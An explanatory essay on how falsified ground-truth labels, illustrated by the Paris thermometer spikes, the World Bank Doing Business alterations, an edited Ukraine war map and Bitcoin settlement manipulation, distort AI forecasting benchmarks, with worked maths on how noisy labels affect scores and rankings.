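# Evaluating AI systems when the ground truth may be falsified

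## What a reference label is and how it can be falsified

Evaluators usually score an AI system by comparing its answers with recorded answers that they take to be correct, which machine-learning researchers call the ground truth, or reference labels. The labels come from sources such as a statistics office, an audited report, a sensor, or a person or program that grades work. All of these sources produce errors, and statisticians have many methods for handling them, but most of the methods assume the errors are unintentional. People sometimes falsify records because money or reputation depends on what the records contain. An evaluator who scores a model against a falsified record will mark some correct answers wrong and some wrong answers correct, and can't detect this from the score alone.

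### The Paris thermometer

Météo-France, the French national weather service, runs an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport outside Paris. In April 2026 the station's readings were also used to settle bets on Polymarket, a prediction market where users buy contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. One popular contract was on the day's highest temperature in Paris. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of 6 April and by 5°C on the evening of 15 April, and each jump set the station's high for the day. On 15 April the temperature had reached 18.8°C in the late afternoon and fallen to 16.9°C before it rose to 21.9°C in twelve minutes. Humidity fell sharply at about the same time.

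Someone made money from each jump. Accounts of the winnings on 6 April differ. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, reports $14,000 for one user, while *Hair dryer trick behind €25,000 win?* (Mealha, 2026) reports almost €30,000. The winnings on the second date are better documented. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) describes a $119 stake that earned a profit of $21,398. This implies a price of about half a cent per dollar of payout, so other traders had given the outcome roughly one chance in 180. According to the French analytics firm Bubblemaps, the stake was twenty times the account's typical wager. The trader later deleted the account.

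Members of Infoclimat, a French weather association, noticed both spikes and alerted Météo-France. So did Ruben Hallali, a meteorologist who watches the station closely because his firm certifies insurance policies for clients there that pay out in specific weather. Technicians inspected the station, and Météo-France then filed a complaint with the airport police for tampering with an automated data system. It told DL News that the complaint rested on "physical findings" at one instrument as well as on the sensor data, but its spokesman declined to give Insurance Journal further details. The battery-powered hair dryer in many accounts of the case comes from speculation on web forums, as does a rival theory involving a lighter.

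Deliberate heating is the most likely explanation, although the evidence is circumstantial and a faulty sensor can also produce a sudden jump. Bubblemaps found that no other station in the area recorded the spike, which rules out a warm gust over the whole district. The fall in humidity fits a real heat source near the instrument better than a fault in the thermometer alone, because warming air lowers its relative humidity. Two such events in nine days, both in the evening and both with a long shot paying out, would also be a remarkable coincidence. The official position is more cautious than some of the headlines. The cybercrime unit of the Paris prosecutor's office opened an investigation on 4 May, according to ANJ's *Promotion of illegal gambling services* (2026), a statement by the French gambling regulator. On 17 July the regulator was still writing only that sensors "may have been hacked".

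24matins' *Polymarket attaque son blocage en France et relance le bras de fer* (2026) reports that Polymarket announced a court challenge in August, the day after the regulator ordered French internet providers to block it. That dispute is about unlicensed gambling, and its outcome will not establish what happened to the thermometer.

Polymarket responded by using readings from another airport, Le Bourget, to settle Paris bets from 19 April. Mealha reports that it did not cancel the earlier contracts or refund the losers, so the April outcomes stand.

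### From the air to the answer key

Suppose a forecasting model had predicted a high of just under 19°C for 15 April. Apart from the twelve minutes in the evening, that forecast was excellent. An evaluator who builds a test from settled bets would still record an error of about three degrees, and would give full marks to a model that had guessed 22°C. Separating four things that people usually call "temperature" helps show where the evaluation went wrong.

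The event is the state of the air over the airport that day. The measurement is what the sensor registered. The published record is the figure that Météo-France released and Polymarket read. The label is the line "highest temperature, 15 April: 22°C" that an evaluator would copy into a test set. Normally each of these follows from the one before it, so the distinction doesn't matter, but someone with a stake in the result can intervene at each step.

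A bettor who changes the event itself, for instance a player who loses a match on purpose, leaves the label true, because the record is right about who won. The suspicion in Paris concerns the measurement. If someone did hold a heat source to the sensor, the sensor probably gave the correct temperature of the air that touched it, but that air was not typical of the airport. People can also interfere with the published record without going near an instrument. Insurance Journal mentions an Israeli journalist who said that Polymarket users had pressed him to change a story about missile strikes outside Jerusalem, and someone edited a published map of the war in Ukraine on which another bet depended. A label can stay wrong even after the record is corrected. If Météo-France removed the two spikes from its archive, a test set made from the settled contracts would still contain them.

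Mealha points out that a betting market has no internal way to check its source, so if the source is corrupt, the market pays out on the corrupt figure. A test set has the same weakness and may be even more exposed, because someone can falsify a reading without having heard of the test. Pilots and air traffic controllers use the data from Charles de Gaulle airport for take-offs, landings and the choice of runway, and insurers use them for claims. A gambler who heats the sensor to win a bet changes the data for all of these people, and for any evaluator who downloads the figures a year later.

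The *reference label*, written *z*, is the recorded answer that an evaluator compares with a model's output. It may differ from the *true value*, written *y*, which is what was actually the case. *Agreement* is the share of items on which the model's answer matches *z*, and *true accuracy* is the share on which it matches *y*. Evaluators can compute only agreement, but they commonly report it as accuracy. Agreement equals true accuracy when every label is right.

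### Honest error and falsification

An *honest error* is a wrong label that nobody wanted to be wrong. The press coverage of the Paris case appears to contain one. Mealha dates the second spike to 19 April, while the other accounts give 15 April. Nobody stood to gain from the discrepancy. Polymarket switched stations on 19 April, so the most likely explanation is that the two dates got mixed up.

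*Systematic error* follows a pattern that can be predicted from the question or the source. A thermometer next to sun-baked tarmac, for example, will read too warm on every clear afternoon. The error is honest, because nobody falsified the readings, but it will still mislead anyone who does not know about the tarmac. "Systematic" describes the pattern of the errors, not their cause.

A *falsified label* is one that someone made wrong, or kept wrong, because someone benefits from the error. For example, an official falsifies a label if they find an honest mistake in last year's figures and leave it there because the wrong number is more convenient.

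A single wrong label doesn't show whether the error was accidental or deliberate. A broken circuit and a hair dryer pointed at the sensor can both produce a recorded reading of 22°C. The difference shows up across many labels, and it matters because methods designed for accidental errors can fail badly on falsified data.

Falsification pushes a label in the direction that benefits the person falsifying it. Someone who has bet on a hot day, for example, would tamper with a thermometer only to raise its reading. Random errors in a noisy thermometer are unrelated to anyone's bets, and over a year of daily highs they partly cancel. Collecting more data of the same kind does little to correct falsification, because the new errors are in the same direction as the old ones.

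Falsified labels also tend to fall on the items that matter most. Tampering takes effort and carries a risk of prosecution, so people have reason to save it for occasions with a large payoff. If both April spikes were false and every other reading that month was sound, then 28 of the 30 daily highs, or 93 per cent, were correct. But the two false readings fell on the days most useful for testing forecasting skill, because the outcome contradicted the expectation. A test made up of the month's biggest surprises might therefore consist largely of false labels. Total betting on each of the two days was more than double the usual volume for a Paris temperature contract in April, and the two contracts together drew about $1.4 million. Some of that money may have arrived after the spikes, as traders reacted to them, so the volume alone is weak evidence of a plan.

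People have bet on the weather for centuries (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), but online markets have increased the sums that could tempt someone to falsify weather data. *Kalshi Teams Up With the Weather Co* (Gil, 2026) reports that trading in climate and weather contracts on Kalshi, another prediction market, had grown by 500 per cent in a year and was on pace for $1.1 billion annually.

Unlike a drifting thermometer, a person who falsifies readings can learn how others got caught and change method. The Paris readings attracted attention because they rose by several degrees within minutes at only one station. A more careful manipulator could wait for a day when the true high was about to fall just short of the figure in the contract, then add half a degree. A comparison with neighbouring stations would be unlikely to expose this, because stations some kilometres apart often differ by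 that much. An error rate that an evaluator measured last year, before the check became known, may therefore be a poor estimate for this year's labels.

Random honest errors could be anywhere in the data, but when someone has a motive to falsify labels, the evaluator can narrow the search to the items on which money or reputation depends and predict which way those items will be wrong.

### Measuring how bad a set of labels is

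For yes-or-no questions, such as "Did the temperature reach 22°C on this day?", two rates describe the errors in a set of labels. The first, *e1*, is the share of true "yes" cases labeled "no". The second, *e0*, is the share of true "no" cases labeled "yes".

| | Label "yes" | Label "no" | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| True value "yes" | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| True value "no" | 12 | 48 | 60 |
| Total | 48 | 52 | 100 |

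Here *e1* is 4/40, or 0.10, and *e0* is 12/60, or 0.20. *Youden's index*, written *J*, combines the two. It carries the name of the statistician William Youden, who proposed it for rating diagnostic tests:

J = 1 − e1 − e0 = 1 − 0.10 − 0.20 = 0.70

The label "yes" appears on 90 per cent of the true "yes" cases and 20 per cent of the true "no" cases. The index *J* is the first percentage minus the second, which here is 0.7. A perfect label has a *J* of 1. When "yes" is equally common in both groups, *J* is 0 and the label carries no information about the truth. A clerk who writes "no" on all 100 questions gets 60 of them right but still has a *J* of 0, so the share of correct labels is a poor guide to how informative they are. When *J* is negative, the label is misleading because "yes" appears more often where the truth is "no".

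A model that answered all of these questions correctly would agree with the labels on 36 + 48 = 84 of them. To score 100, a model would have to reproduce all sixteen errors.

Because *e1* and *e0* are averages, they can hide the concentration described above. Suppose that 15 of the 60 true "no" days attracted heavy betting, and that all twelve false "yes" labels fall among those 15. Then *e0* is 12/15, or 0.80, on the heavily bet days and zero on the others. If *e1* is 0.10 throughout, *J* is 0.70 overall, but it is 0.90 on the other days and only 0.10 on the heavily bet days, where the labels are close to useless.

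### Where AI developers use labels

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of questions with a reference label for each. The model answers the questions, a program compares its answers with the labels, and the developer publishes how often they match. A false label distorts the score and can change which of two models looks better, but it does not change the models themselves.

A *reward signal* is a number that a training program computes for each of a model's outputs. The program then adjusts the model to make outputs with high rewards more likely. It often computes the reward by comparing the output with a reference label. If that label is false, training makes the false answer more likely the next time a similar question comes up.

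For both purposes, developers draw on three groups of sources in which somebody may gain from a false entry. The first is public statistics, such as temperatures and growth rates. Voters and lenders judge governments by some of these figures, and the same governments fund the offices that compile them. The second is audited accounts. A company's managers prepare them, the company pays the auditor, and the accounts affect the share price and often the managers' own bonuses. The third is graders, the people, programs or AI models that decide whether an output is good or correct. Graders can also have their own reasons to misreport. A grader's verdict goes into the data as the label, and an evaluator usually has no sensor or archive to check it against.

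## Choosing a source and wording the question

Anyone who writes a forecasting question has to name in advance the publication that will settle it, called the *resolution source*. Whether a source is suitable depends on the route that a particular figure takes to the evaluator. A good reputation is not enough, since the Paris thermometer belonged to a respected weather service.

An evaluator can vet a source by listing every step at which someone handles the figure, from the first measurement to the evaluator's own spreadsheet. The questions to ask at each step are who would gain if the figure changed, in which direction they would want it to move, who could change it, and who would notice and how soon.

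Almost every figure worth forecasting matters to somebody, so a motive to falsify it does not by itself disqualify a source. A source becomes a problem when one person could falsify the figure alone and no outsider has a record that would contradict it. Noting whether someone would want the figure to be higher or lower is useful even for an acceptable source, because the evaluator then knows which labels to doubt first.

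### Bending a figure without forging it

Someone who wants a different number rarely needs to invent one. *Doing Business* was the World Bank's annual ranking of countries by how easy their regulations made it to run a company. The bank's board published *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale into altered data in those editions. WilmerHale reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees.

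In autumn 2017 the bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and Chinese officials were complaining about their country's rank of 78th. On 16 October a manager sent the finished report to the printer with China at 85th. Aides to the bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, then had the team hold publication and simulate a new method that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, the bank's chief executive, ruled it out for political reasons and asked for another simulation that counted only the better of Beijing and Shanghai. That change would have raised other countries too. Finally, the team looked for individual entries that were open to "reasonable question" and would do the "least damage" elsewhere. They altered three entries, which returned China to 78th.

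One of the three concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. A reviewer who saw only that entry would have found the judgement defensible. The falsification was in choosing which entries to reconsider. If a country's record contains ten honest mistakes, five in its favour and five against, someone who corrects only the five against it makes five accurate corrections and leaves the score too high. This is *selective revision*, and checking each correction separately will not expose it.

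Simeon Djankov, one of the ranking's founders, did something similar with the 2020 edition, according to Machen and colleagues. He wanted Jordan off the top of the list of most improved countries and sent an employee there to look for errors. The employee found the data correct, so the team raised Saudi Arabia's score until it passed Jordan's. Djankov also refused to count three reforms in Azerbaijan and brought forward a change of method after learning that it would lower that country's score. He said he suspected the Azeri government of influencing the people who supplied the data. If he was right, his changes may have made the score more accurate, but when one official can overrule the team's own audit, an outsider can't tell whether he is correcting the data or acting on a grudge.

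Staff knew about the changes but kept quiet. Many feared Djankov, and those on short contracts feared losing their jobs if the bank didn't renew them, which for some would have meant leaving the United States. Nobody reported the China changes internally until June 2020, more than two and a half years after publication. The bank had another conflict of interest because it sold governments advice on improving the conditions that the ranking measured.

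Who was responsible remains in dispute. Georgieva, who had gone on to lead the IMF, said in a statement it published that she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings about her role (IMF, 2021). *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021) reports that the fund's board kept her on because its own review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had acted improperly. The alterations themselves are well established, since an earlier internal review had found them. The World Bank discontinued the ranking (World Bank, 2021).

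### The US employment figures

On 1 August 2025 President Trump dismissed Erika McEntarfer, the commissioner of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which publishes the main US figures on employment and inflation. That morning the BLS had reported weak hiring in July and made large downward revisions to its figures for the previous two months. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* quotes his claim that the numbers were "rigged". He offered no evidence, and Mutikani (2026) found in *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* that none had emerged a year later.

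Large revisions are a normal result of how the agency works. Its first monthly estimate comes from a survey of employers, and it revises that estimate twice as late answers arrive. According to Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026), the average change between the first and third versions in 2025 was 53,000 jobs, up or down. Once a year the agency also adjusts its estimates to match tax records that nearly all employers file. The average size of that correction over the previous ten years was 0.2 per cent of employment, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026).

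The correction for March 2025 was much larger, removing 862,000 jobs, or about 0.5 per cent. Reuters reports that estimated job growth for all of 2025 fell from 584,000 to 181,000. An August 2026 report on the website of radio station 93.5 The Lloyd blames low response rates and trouble with the agency's statistical model since the pandemic. The preliminary correction for March 2026 is only 79,000.

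A big revision shows that the first figure was imprecise and that the agency corrected it in public. It is poor evidence of falsification, and in this case the revisions were downward, which counts against the charge that officials were flattering the government. The agency kept reporting bad news after the dismissal, including job losses in several months. On 7 August 2026, hours before the Senate confirmed a new commissioner, it published the largest downward revisions since those that led to McEntarfer's dismissal. PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) describes another weak report on 4 December. Evidence of falsification would look more like the *Doing Business* case, with witnesses and emails showing that someone replaced the figure the staff had calculated.

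Evaluators also have to judge whether a source will stay reliable, and for the BLS the signs are mixed. The White House first nominated E.J. Antoni, a critic of the agency, to lead it. Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses* notes that he had favoured publishing jobs data quarterly instead of monthly. Quarterly publication would not falsify the data, but it would delay bad news and leave evaluators with fewer labels. The White House withdrew the nomination for lack of votes. Brett Matsumoto, an economist who joined the agency in 2015, took over on 11 August 2026. He had told senators that he did not believe anyone had fabricated the agency's data, and that career staff would approve any change of method and announce it in advance.

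However, the administration has disbanded the agency's outside advisory boards, and more than a third of the agency's senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. A government shutdown stopped the household survey in October 2025, so there is no unemployment rate for that month, the first gap in the agency's history. The administration also plans to remove job protection from about 50,000 federal employees, and Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, fears that this will include the agency's statisticians. *Instilling Trust through Statistics* (Kroese, 2025) lists legal independence and adequate funding among the main protections for a statistics office, and reports that the agency's budget has fallen by 22 per cent since 2010 after inflation.

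For the monthly payroll figure, the evaluator's list might look like this:

| Hand | Who gains, and in which direction | Who could change the figure | Who would notice |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Employers in the survey | Almost nobody, since one firm barely moves the total | The person who fills in the form | The agency, when the tax records arrive |
| Agency staff | Anyone afraid of dismissal, upwards | Several people acting together | Colleagues, and firms that publish rival estimates |
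| Commissioner and White House | The government of the day, upwards | The commissioner, through methods and release dates; the president, through dismissals | Career staff and outside economists |
| News sites and data vendors | Usually nobody, unless bets settle on their pages | An editor or programmer | Anyone who opens the agency's own table |
| The evaluator | The developer under test, in whichever direction suits its model | Whoever builds the test set | Anyone with a dated copy of the release |

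Based on current evidence, the figure is usable as a label. The second row is worth watching, because everyone at the agency now knows that someone can lose their job over a weak report.

### Asking about the report or about the world

A question can be about what the source will publish or about what will be true. For example, the answer to "What rank will *Doing Business 2018* give China?" is 78, but the answer to "What rank do the usual method and the team's own data give China?" is 85. A model that answered 85 to both would have interpreted the data correctly but failed to predict what the World Bank would do with them.

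The label for a question about the report is correct as long as the evaluator copies it correctly. Such a question measures how well a model predicts what an institution publishes, including its mistakes and any falsification. That is what a trader wants to know before a data release, but a high score doesn't prove that the model understands the economy. A question about the world measures that understanding directly, but its label is only as accurate as the source.

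Evaluators get into trouble when they ask about the world and score with the report. Suppose a model puts the chance of an event at 30 per cent. It also knows that the source records a false "yes" in 20 per cent of the cases where the event does not happen, and never records a false "no". The chance that the source will publish "yes" is then

0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20 = 0.44

So the right answer is 30 per cent if the question is about the world and 44 per cent if it is about the report. A careful evaluator can ask both questions. The 14-point gap shows how unreliable the model rates the source. The evaluator can score the answer about the report on publication day, but scoring the answer about the world requires independent evidence, which will never arrive for some questions.

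The two questions can have different answers even when no one is dishonest. BLS reported a loss of 6,000 jobs for November 2026, so "Will the agency's first report show a fall?" resolves to "yes". It is unclear whether employment really fell, because the usual revision is several times larger than the reported loss, and EconoTimes' *Revelio Labs Estimates U.S. Nonfarm Employment Rose by 37,600 Jobs in November* (2026) reports a private estimate that shows a rise.

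### The road junction in Myrnohrad

Polymarket settled a contract on the war in Ukraine using a map that someone had altered. The Institute for the Study of War, a Washington think tank, updates the map daily to show the front line, with Russian captures in red. Under the full rule, which Struct displays beside the trading data, the contract would pay "yes" if any part of a specific road junction in the eastern town of Myrnohrad appeared in red by 11:59 p.m. Eastern time on 15 November 2025. Polymarket could use a second map, DeepStateMap, if the first became unavailable, and press reports if both became permanently unavailable. Once Russia had captured the junction, a later loss of control would not count. The rule also excluded "temporary glitches or errors in the map".

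Russian troops were then on the outskirts of the town. Shortly before the contract resolved, someone edited the map to show a Russian advance. Responsible Statecraft's *Think tanker altered Ukraine war map before big Polymarket payout* reports that there was no other sign of this advance. Polymarket paid out on "yes". By the next morning the advance was gone from the map, and Ukraine was still fighting for the town when the article appeared. Some winners stood to profit by up to 33,000 per cent, which implies that they paid about 0.3 cents per dollar of payout. Responsible Statecraft puts the total stakes at $1.3 million, while Struct shows a volume of $289,000 for this contract. The larger figure may include other bets on the town.

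The Institute for the Study of War's *Statement on ISW Mapping Methodology* (2025), dated 17 November, calls the edit "unauthorized and unapproved" and apologizes to readers. It says the edit was made on the night of 15–16 November, Washington time, and removed before the next working day began. This conflicts with 404 Media's *'Unauthorized' Edit to Ukraine's Frontline Maps Point to Polymarket's War Betting*, which reports that the false advance was on the map by 10:48 UTC on 15 November, early that morning in Washington.

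The statement contains nothing about gambling, though the institute told 404 Media that it "strenuously objects" to the use of its maps to settle bets. On 18 November the institute removed a researcher's name from its website. An unnamed source told Responsible Statecraft that the institute had fired the researcher, but the institute has not confirmed this. The article does not identify any bet that the researcher held, so the motive is an inference from the timing. Traders also point out that on 29 October, just before another contract settled, the map showed a railway in Kupiansk under Russian control and rival maps did not. That is weaker evidence, because honest mapmakers often disagree about a moving front.

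Under the rule, a later loss of control did not count, so restoring the map after a brief falsification did not change the outcome. DeepStateMap could be used only if the institute's map was missing, not if it was wrong. The exclusion of errors arguably covered this case, but payment was immediate, so nobody had time to invoke it. The institute now puts a notice on the map while its staff are editing and another when the day's changes are final, so an evaluator can at least wait for the second notice.

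### Ten seconds of Bitcoin trading

Polymarket's five-minute Bitcoin contract pays $1 if the price at the end of a five-minute window is at or above the price at the start. A service called Chainlink computes both prices from many exchanges, and no editor could tamper with the result. *Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (Dai, Jia and Yu, 2026) shows how traders could still move the result by buying or selling Bitcoin itself just before the close.

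They compared trading on Binance, the largest exchange, before and after the contract's launch on 12 February 2026. After the launch, one-sided trading in the last ten seconds of each window rose by about 50 per cent. In the 6 per cent of windows where the bet was still close to even, the final jump was about 3.9 times as large as in the others. About a quarter of the price movement in the close windows, and a tenth in the rest, reversed within ten seconds. Price movements caused by real news do not usually reverse like this.

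The study then classifies the tenth of windows with the most unusual closing trades as manipulated. When the late trades ran against a side with a 90 to 100 per cent chance of winning, that side lost 34 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent in normal windows. Of some 243,000 accounts, 821 made $8.2 million in the manipulated windows and broke even elsewhere. These figures need some caution because heavy trading moves prices whatever its purpose, and Dai and colleagues identified the manipulators by their profits, without direct evidence of intent. They also consider whether market makers were merely hedging by buying Bitcoin to offset contracts they had sold. However, a nearly decided contract leaves little to hedge, and a hedger would build up a position gradually.

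Better evidence came from a change in Polymarket's settlement rule. In August 2026 it began settling on an average price, which from 14 August covered the last 60 seconds. A ten-second push then moved the result only a sixth as much, and the closing burst largely disappeared. Accounts that had made $7.4 million in manipulated windows during the 79 days before the change made $8,000 in the 79 days after it. Any group chosen for its past winnings would probably do worse later, but that cannot explain why the burst went away. A fifteen-minute contract with the original settlement rule had shown a rise of only 7 per cent, with no reversal.

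In the study's model, length helps because a late push can decide the outcome only if the earlier buys and sells have cancelled out, and this becomes less likely as orders accumulate. If 40 per cent of ordinary orders come from traders who know which way the price should go, and the rest are random, each order points the right way 70 per cent of the time. Two earlier orders then cancel out 42 per cent of the time, ten about 10 per cent, and twenty about 3 per cent.

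The recorded prices were accurate throughout, but traders had moved the price itself. A label copied from the contract is therefore true, but it is weak evidence of whether a model can predict Bitcoin's price movements over five minutes. Chainlink's use of many exchanges gave limited protection because other traders profit from closing any price gap between exchanges. They do this almost at once, so a price change forced on Binance soon spreads to the others.

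### Resolution rules and their costs

Polymarket's remedy works outside finance too. Where possible, the answer should not depend on a single moment. A five-degree spike that lasts twelve minutes can set a day's highest temperature, but it raises the 24-hour average by only about 0.04°C. But averaging changes the question, and someone who studies heatwaves or market crashes needs the extremes.

Requiring several independent sources to agree would probably have stopped the Myrnohrad payout. Independent sources need separate staff, funding and measurements, since ten newspapers that print the same BLS release count as one source. But honest sources can disagree, which leaves some questions unresolved. If two employment estimates had to show the same sign, the question for November 2026 would have no answer. Most questions lost this way are close calls, so the test also becomes easier.

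A waiting period gives other people time to object. One day would have been enough in Myrnohrad, but *Doing Business* would have needed almost three years, so a delay catches only falsifications that somebody is ready to correct quickly. Waiting is also a problem in AI evaluation because developers may replace a model before its answers can be scored, and its successor may have seen the outcome in training.

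A policy on revisions states which version of a figure counts, whether the first release, the third, or whatever the source shows on a fixed date. First releases are quick but noisy. Later ones are usually closer to the truth, but every extra version gives an interested party another chance to revise the figure selectively. The evaluator should save a dated copy of each version, which requires little more than storage and some discipline. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) mentions the energy company Enron, which drastically changed its 1998–2001 earnings in 2002. Many databases no longer hold the original numbers. The copy should come from the publisher's own table, because secondary accounts differ. For the revision to September and October 2026 payrolls, PBS News gives 78,000 jobs and Econbrowser gives 135,000.

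Finally, the evaluator can reserve the right to void a question whose source has failed. Polymarket let the Paris contracts stand, so anyone who copied their outcomes into a test set would need this right. This rule is also the easiest to abuse. An evaluator could void the items that a favoured model got wrong, and a bettor who expects to lose could tamper with the source obviously enough to get the bet cancelled. Voiding also tends to remove surprises, which are the most informative items. The evaluator can reduce these problems by writing down the grounds for voiding in advance, leaving the decision to someone who cannot see the models' answers, and publishing the score with and without the voided items.

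### What forecasting benchmarks do

Current AI forecasting benchmarks use little of this, judging by the question templates of ForecastBench, one of the best documented. Paleka and colleagues reproduce these templates and tabulate 6,402 questions. About half ask whether violent events in a country will increase according to ACLED, a conflict database. Another 2,027 come from platforms where people forecast, including 914 from Polymarket. The rest follow fixed templates about share prices, interest rates, Wikipedia entries and French weather stations.

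Each template relies on one source. The Wikipedia questions begin "According to Wikipedia", so they ask what a source reports. The weather questions ask about the temperature itself, but they use the daily average instead of the maximum, so a short spike has little effect on the answer. None of the templates includes a second source, a waiting period, a revision policy or grounds for voiding a question. These omissions matter most for the conflict questions, which compare the latest 30 days with the average of the previous 360. Their answer depends on how complete the last month's count is when the evaluator downloads it.

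Other test builders have a language model write questions from news articles and settle them with a search tool. In earlier work by some of the same researchers, this method settled 1 to 5 per cent of questions wrongly. Paleka and colleagues add that Polymarket has repeatedly settled contracts wrongly or controversially.

Most of their criticism concerns flaws that can inflate a score even when every label is right. Many benchmarks test models on past events, and the choice of questions can give the answer away. If an evaluator in 2025 asks a model whether Queen Elizabeth will live to 100, the answer must be "no", because a "yes" could not have been known before 2026. At least 3.8 per cent of the questions in one dataset and 10 per cent in another had this kind of flaw. Search engines also return pages written after the evaluator's cut-off date. On one set of four-choice questions made from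 news articles, a small 2021 model with no access to news scored up to 80 per cent, while guessing would score 25 per cent.

Models can also copy human forecasts they find online, which makes a comparison with human forecasters circular. A model can rank first through one lucky bet, for example by treating a single result in the 2024 US election as certain and answering every related question accordingly. Paleka and colleagues argue that these flaws make published scores hard to trust, but they do not claim to have shown that the scores are too high.

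They also work out what wrong labels do to a forecaster's incentives. Their example uses the logarithmic score, which penalises a forecaster heavily for giving a low probability to something that the label says happened. Suppose that true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that a share η of labels is flipped at random. An honest forecaster's average penalty is ½ + η. A forecaster who never goes below a floor *t* or above 1 − *t* has an average penalty of

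½ + η − t(1 + 2η) − ln(1 − t)

This is lowest at t = 2η/(1 + 2η). If 5 per cent of labels are wrong, the best floor is about 0.09, so a forecaster who considers an event almost impossible does better by reporting 9 per cent. The calculation assumes that errors are equally likely in both directions and on every question, but falsifiers choose which answers to change and in which direction. If they only turn "no" into "yes", and only for unlikely events, a forecaster gains by raising its probabilities for those events and leaving the rest unchanged.

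## How false labels change scores and rankings

The effect of false labels on a ranking depends more on whether each model's errors match those labels than on how many labels are false.

### When the model and the labels err independently

Take a test made of yes-or-no questions. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong. With only two possible answers, the model agrees with the label when both are right or both are wrong. Suppose the model is equally accurate on items with true and false labels. Then both are right on a share a(1 − e) of the items and both are wrong on (1 − a)e, so

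agreement = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e

Suppose a test has 1,000 questions, 100 of which have false labels, and Model A is right 95 per cent of the time. It matches 855 of the 900 true labels. On the other 100 questions, the evaluator marks its 95 right answers wrong and its five mistakes correct. Model A therefore scores 860 out of 1,000, or 86 per cent.

The formula can also be written as e + a(1 − 2e). When *e* is 0.10, a perfect model scores 90, and each extra point of true accuracy adds 0.8 points to the score. Gaps between models therefore shrink by a fifth, but their order stays the same, provided that each model's errors are independent of the label errors.

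In *Spam Filter Evaluation with Imprecise Ground Truth*, Cormack and Kołcz (2009) scored 17 spam filters against two sets of labels, one from web volunteers and a more careful one from the organisers of a filtering competition. The best filter's error rate was 6.8 per cent on the volunteers' labels and 1.8 per cent on the organisers'; the worst filter's rates were 9.7 and 6.0 per cent. The two rankings were nearly the same, and no pair of filters that changed places differed significantly. However, on a measure based on the filters' suspicion scores instead of their yes-or-no verdicts, the best filter looked mediocre under both sets of labels.

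Every model on a test is scored against the same wrong labels, so some of the random error they cause cancels out when models are compared. *BigO(Bench)* (2025) measured this effect in a test of whether language models can write code with a given running time and memory use. Treating each model as if it had its own set of wrong labels overstated the random variation in the gap between two models' scores by a factor of 1.8 to 3.0.

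Even when independence holds, false labels can rank models incorrectly if they are more common in one category than another. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020) proves that a perfect model still has the highest expected score if the chance of each wrong label depends only on the true category and the correct label is always the most likely. The proof does not cover the order of imperfect models. In the earlier table of 40 true "yes" and 60 true "no" cases, with error rates of 0.10 and 0.20, a perfect model agrees with 84 labels. A mistake on a true "yes" case lowers expected agreement by 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 labels, while a mistake on a true "no" case lowers it by 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A model with twelve mistakes, all on "no" cases, therefore has an expected score of 76.8, higher than the 76 of a model with ten mistakes, all on "yes" cases.

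### A model that copies the source

Model B has learned to reproduce the source. It gives the same answer as the label on 98 per cent of items, whether the label is true or false. Here are both models on the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| True label, model agrees and is right | 855 | 882 |
| True label, model disagrees and is wrong | 45 | 18 |
| False label, model agrees and is wrong | 5 | 98 |
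| False label, model disagrees and is right | 95 | 2 |
| **Agreement** | **86.0%** | **98.0%** |
| **True accuracy** | **95.0%** | **88.4%** |

B scores 12 points higher than A, even though it is the less accurate model. A's whole advantage in true accuracy comes from the 100 items with false labels, where the evaluator counts A's correct answers as errors. On the other 900, B is right slightly more often.

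### What the error rate alone reveals

Suppose the evaluator has only the two scores and a reliable estimate that 10 per cent of the labels are wrong. Let *d* be the share of items on which a model disagrees with the label, and *x* the share on which the label is false and the model repeats it. The remaining false labels, e − x, are items where the model disagrees and is right. Its other disagreements, d − (e − x), are mistakes, and so are the *x* items where it repeats a false label. Its true error rate is therefore d − e + 2x, which gives

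true accuracy = agreement + e − 2x

The evaluator doesn't know *x* but can bound it. *x* is at most *e*, because a model cannot repeat more false labels than there are. *x* is at least zero, and also at least *e* − *d*, because the model disagrees with the labels on only *d* of the items.

Model A disagrees with 14 per cent of the labels, so its *x* could be from 0 to 10 per cent. Its true accuracy is then between 86 + 10 − 20 = 76 per cent and 86 + 10 = 96 per cent. Model B disagrees with only 2 per cent, so it must repeat false labels on at least 8 per cent of the items. Its true accuracy is between 98 + 10 − 20 = 88 per cent and 98 + 10 − 16 = 92 per cent.

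The ranges overlap, and A could be anywhere from 16 points worse than B to 8 points better. A is certainly the better model if it repeats fewer than 20 of the 100 false labels, and B is certainly better if A repeats more than 40. From 20 to 40, the ranking also depends on how many B repeats.

*Evaluating Classifiers by Means of Test Data with Noisy Labels* (Lam and Stork, 2003) derives upper and lower bounds for evaluation on mislabelled test data. Cormack and Kołcz show how badly wrong labels affect the evaluation of very accurate systems. If 6 per cent of labels are wrong, a spam filter with a true error rate of 0.5 per cent can have a measured error rate of 5.5 to 6.5 per cent. A filter that makes twice as many mistakes can have a measured rate of 5 to 7 per cent, so it may appear to be the better filter.

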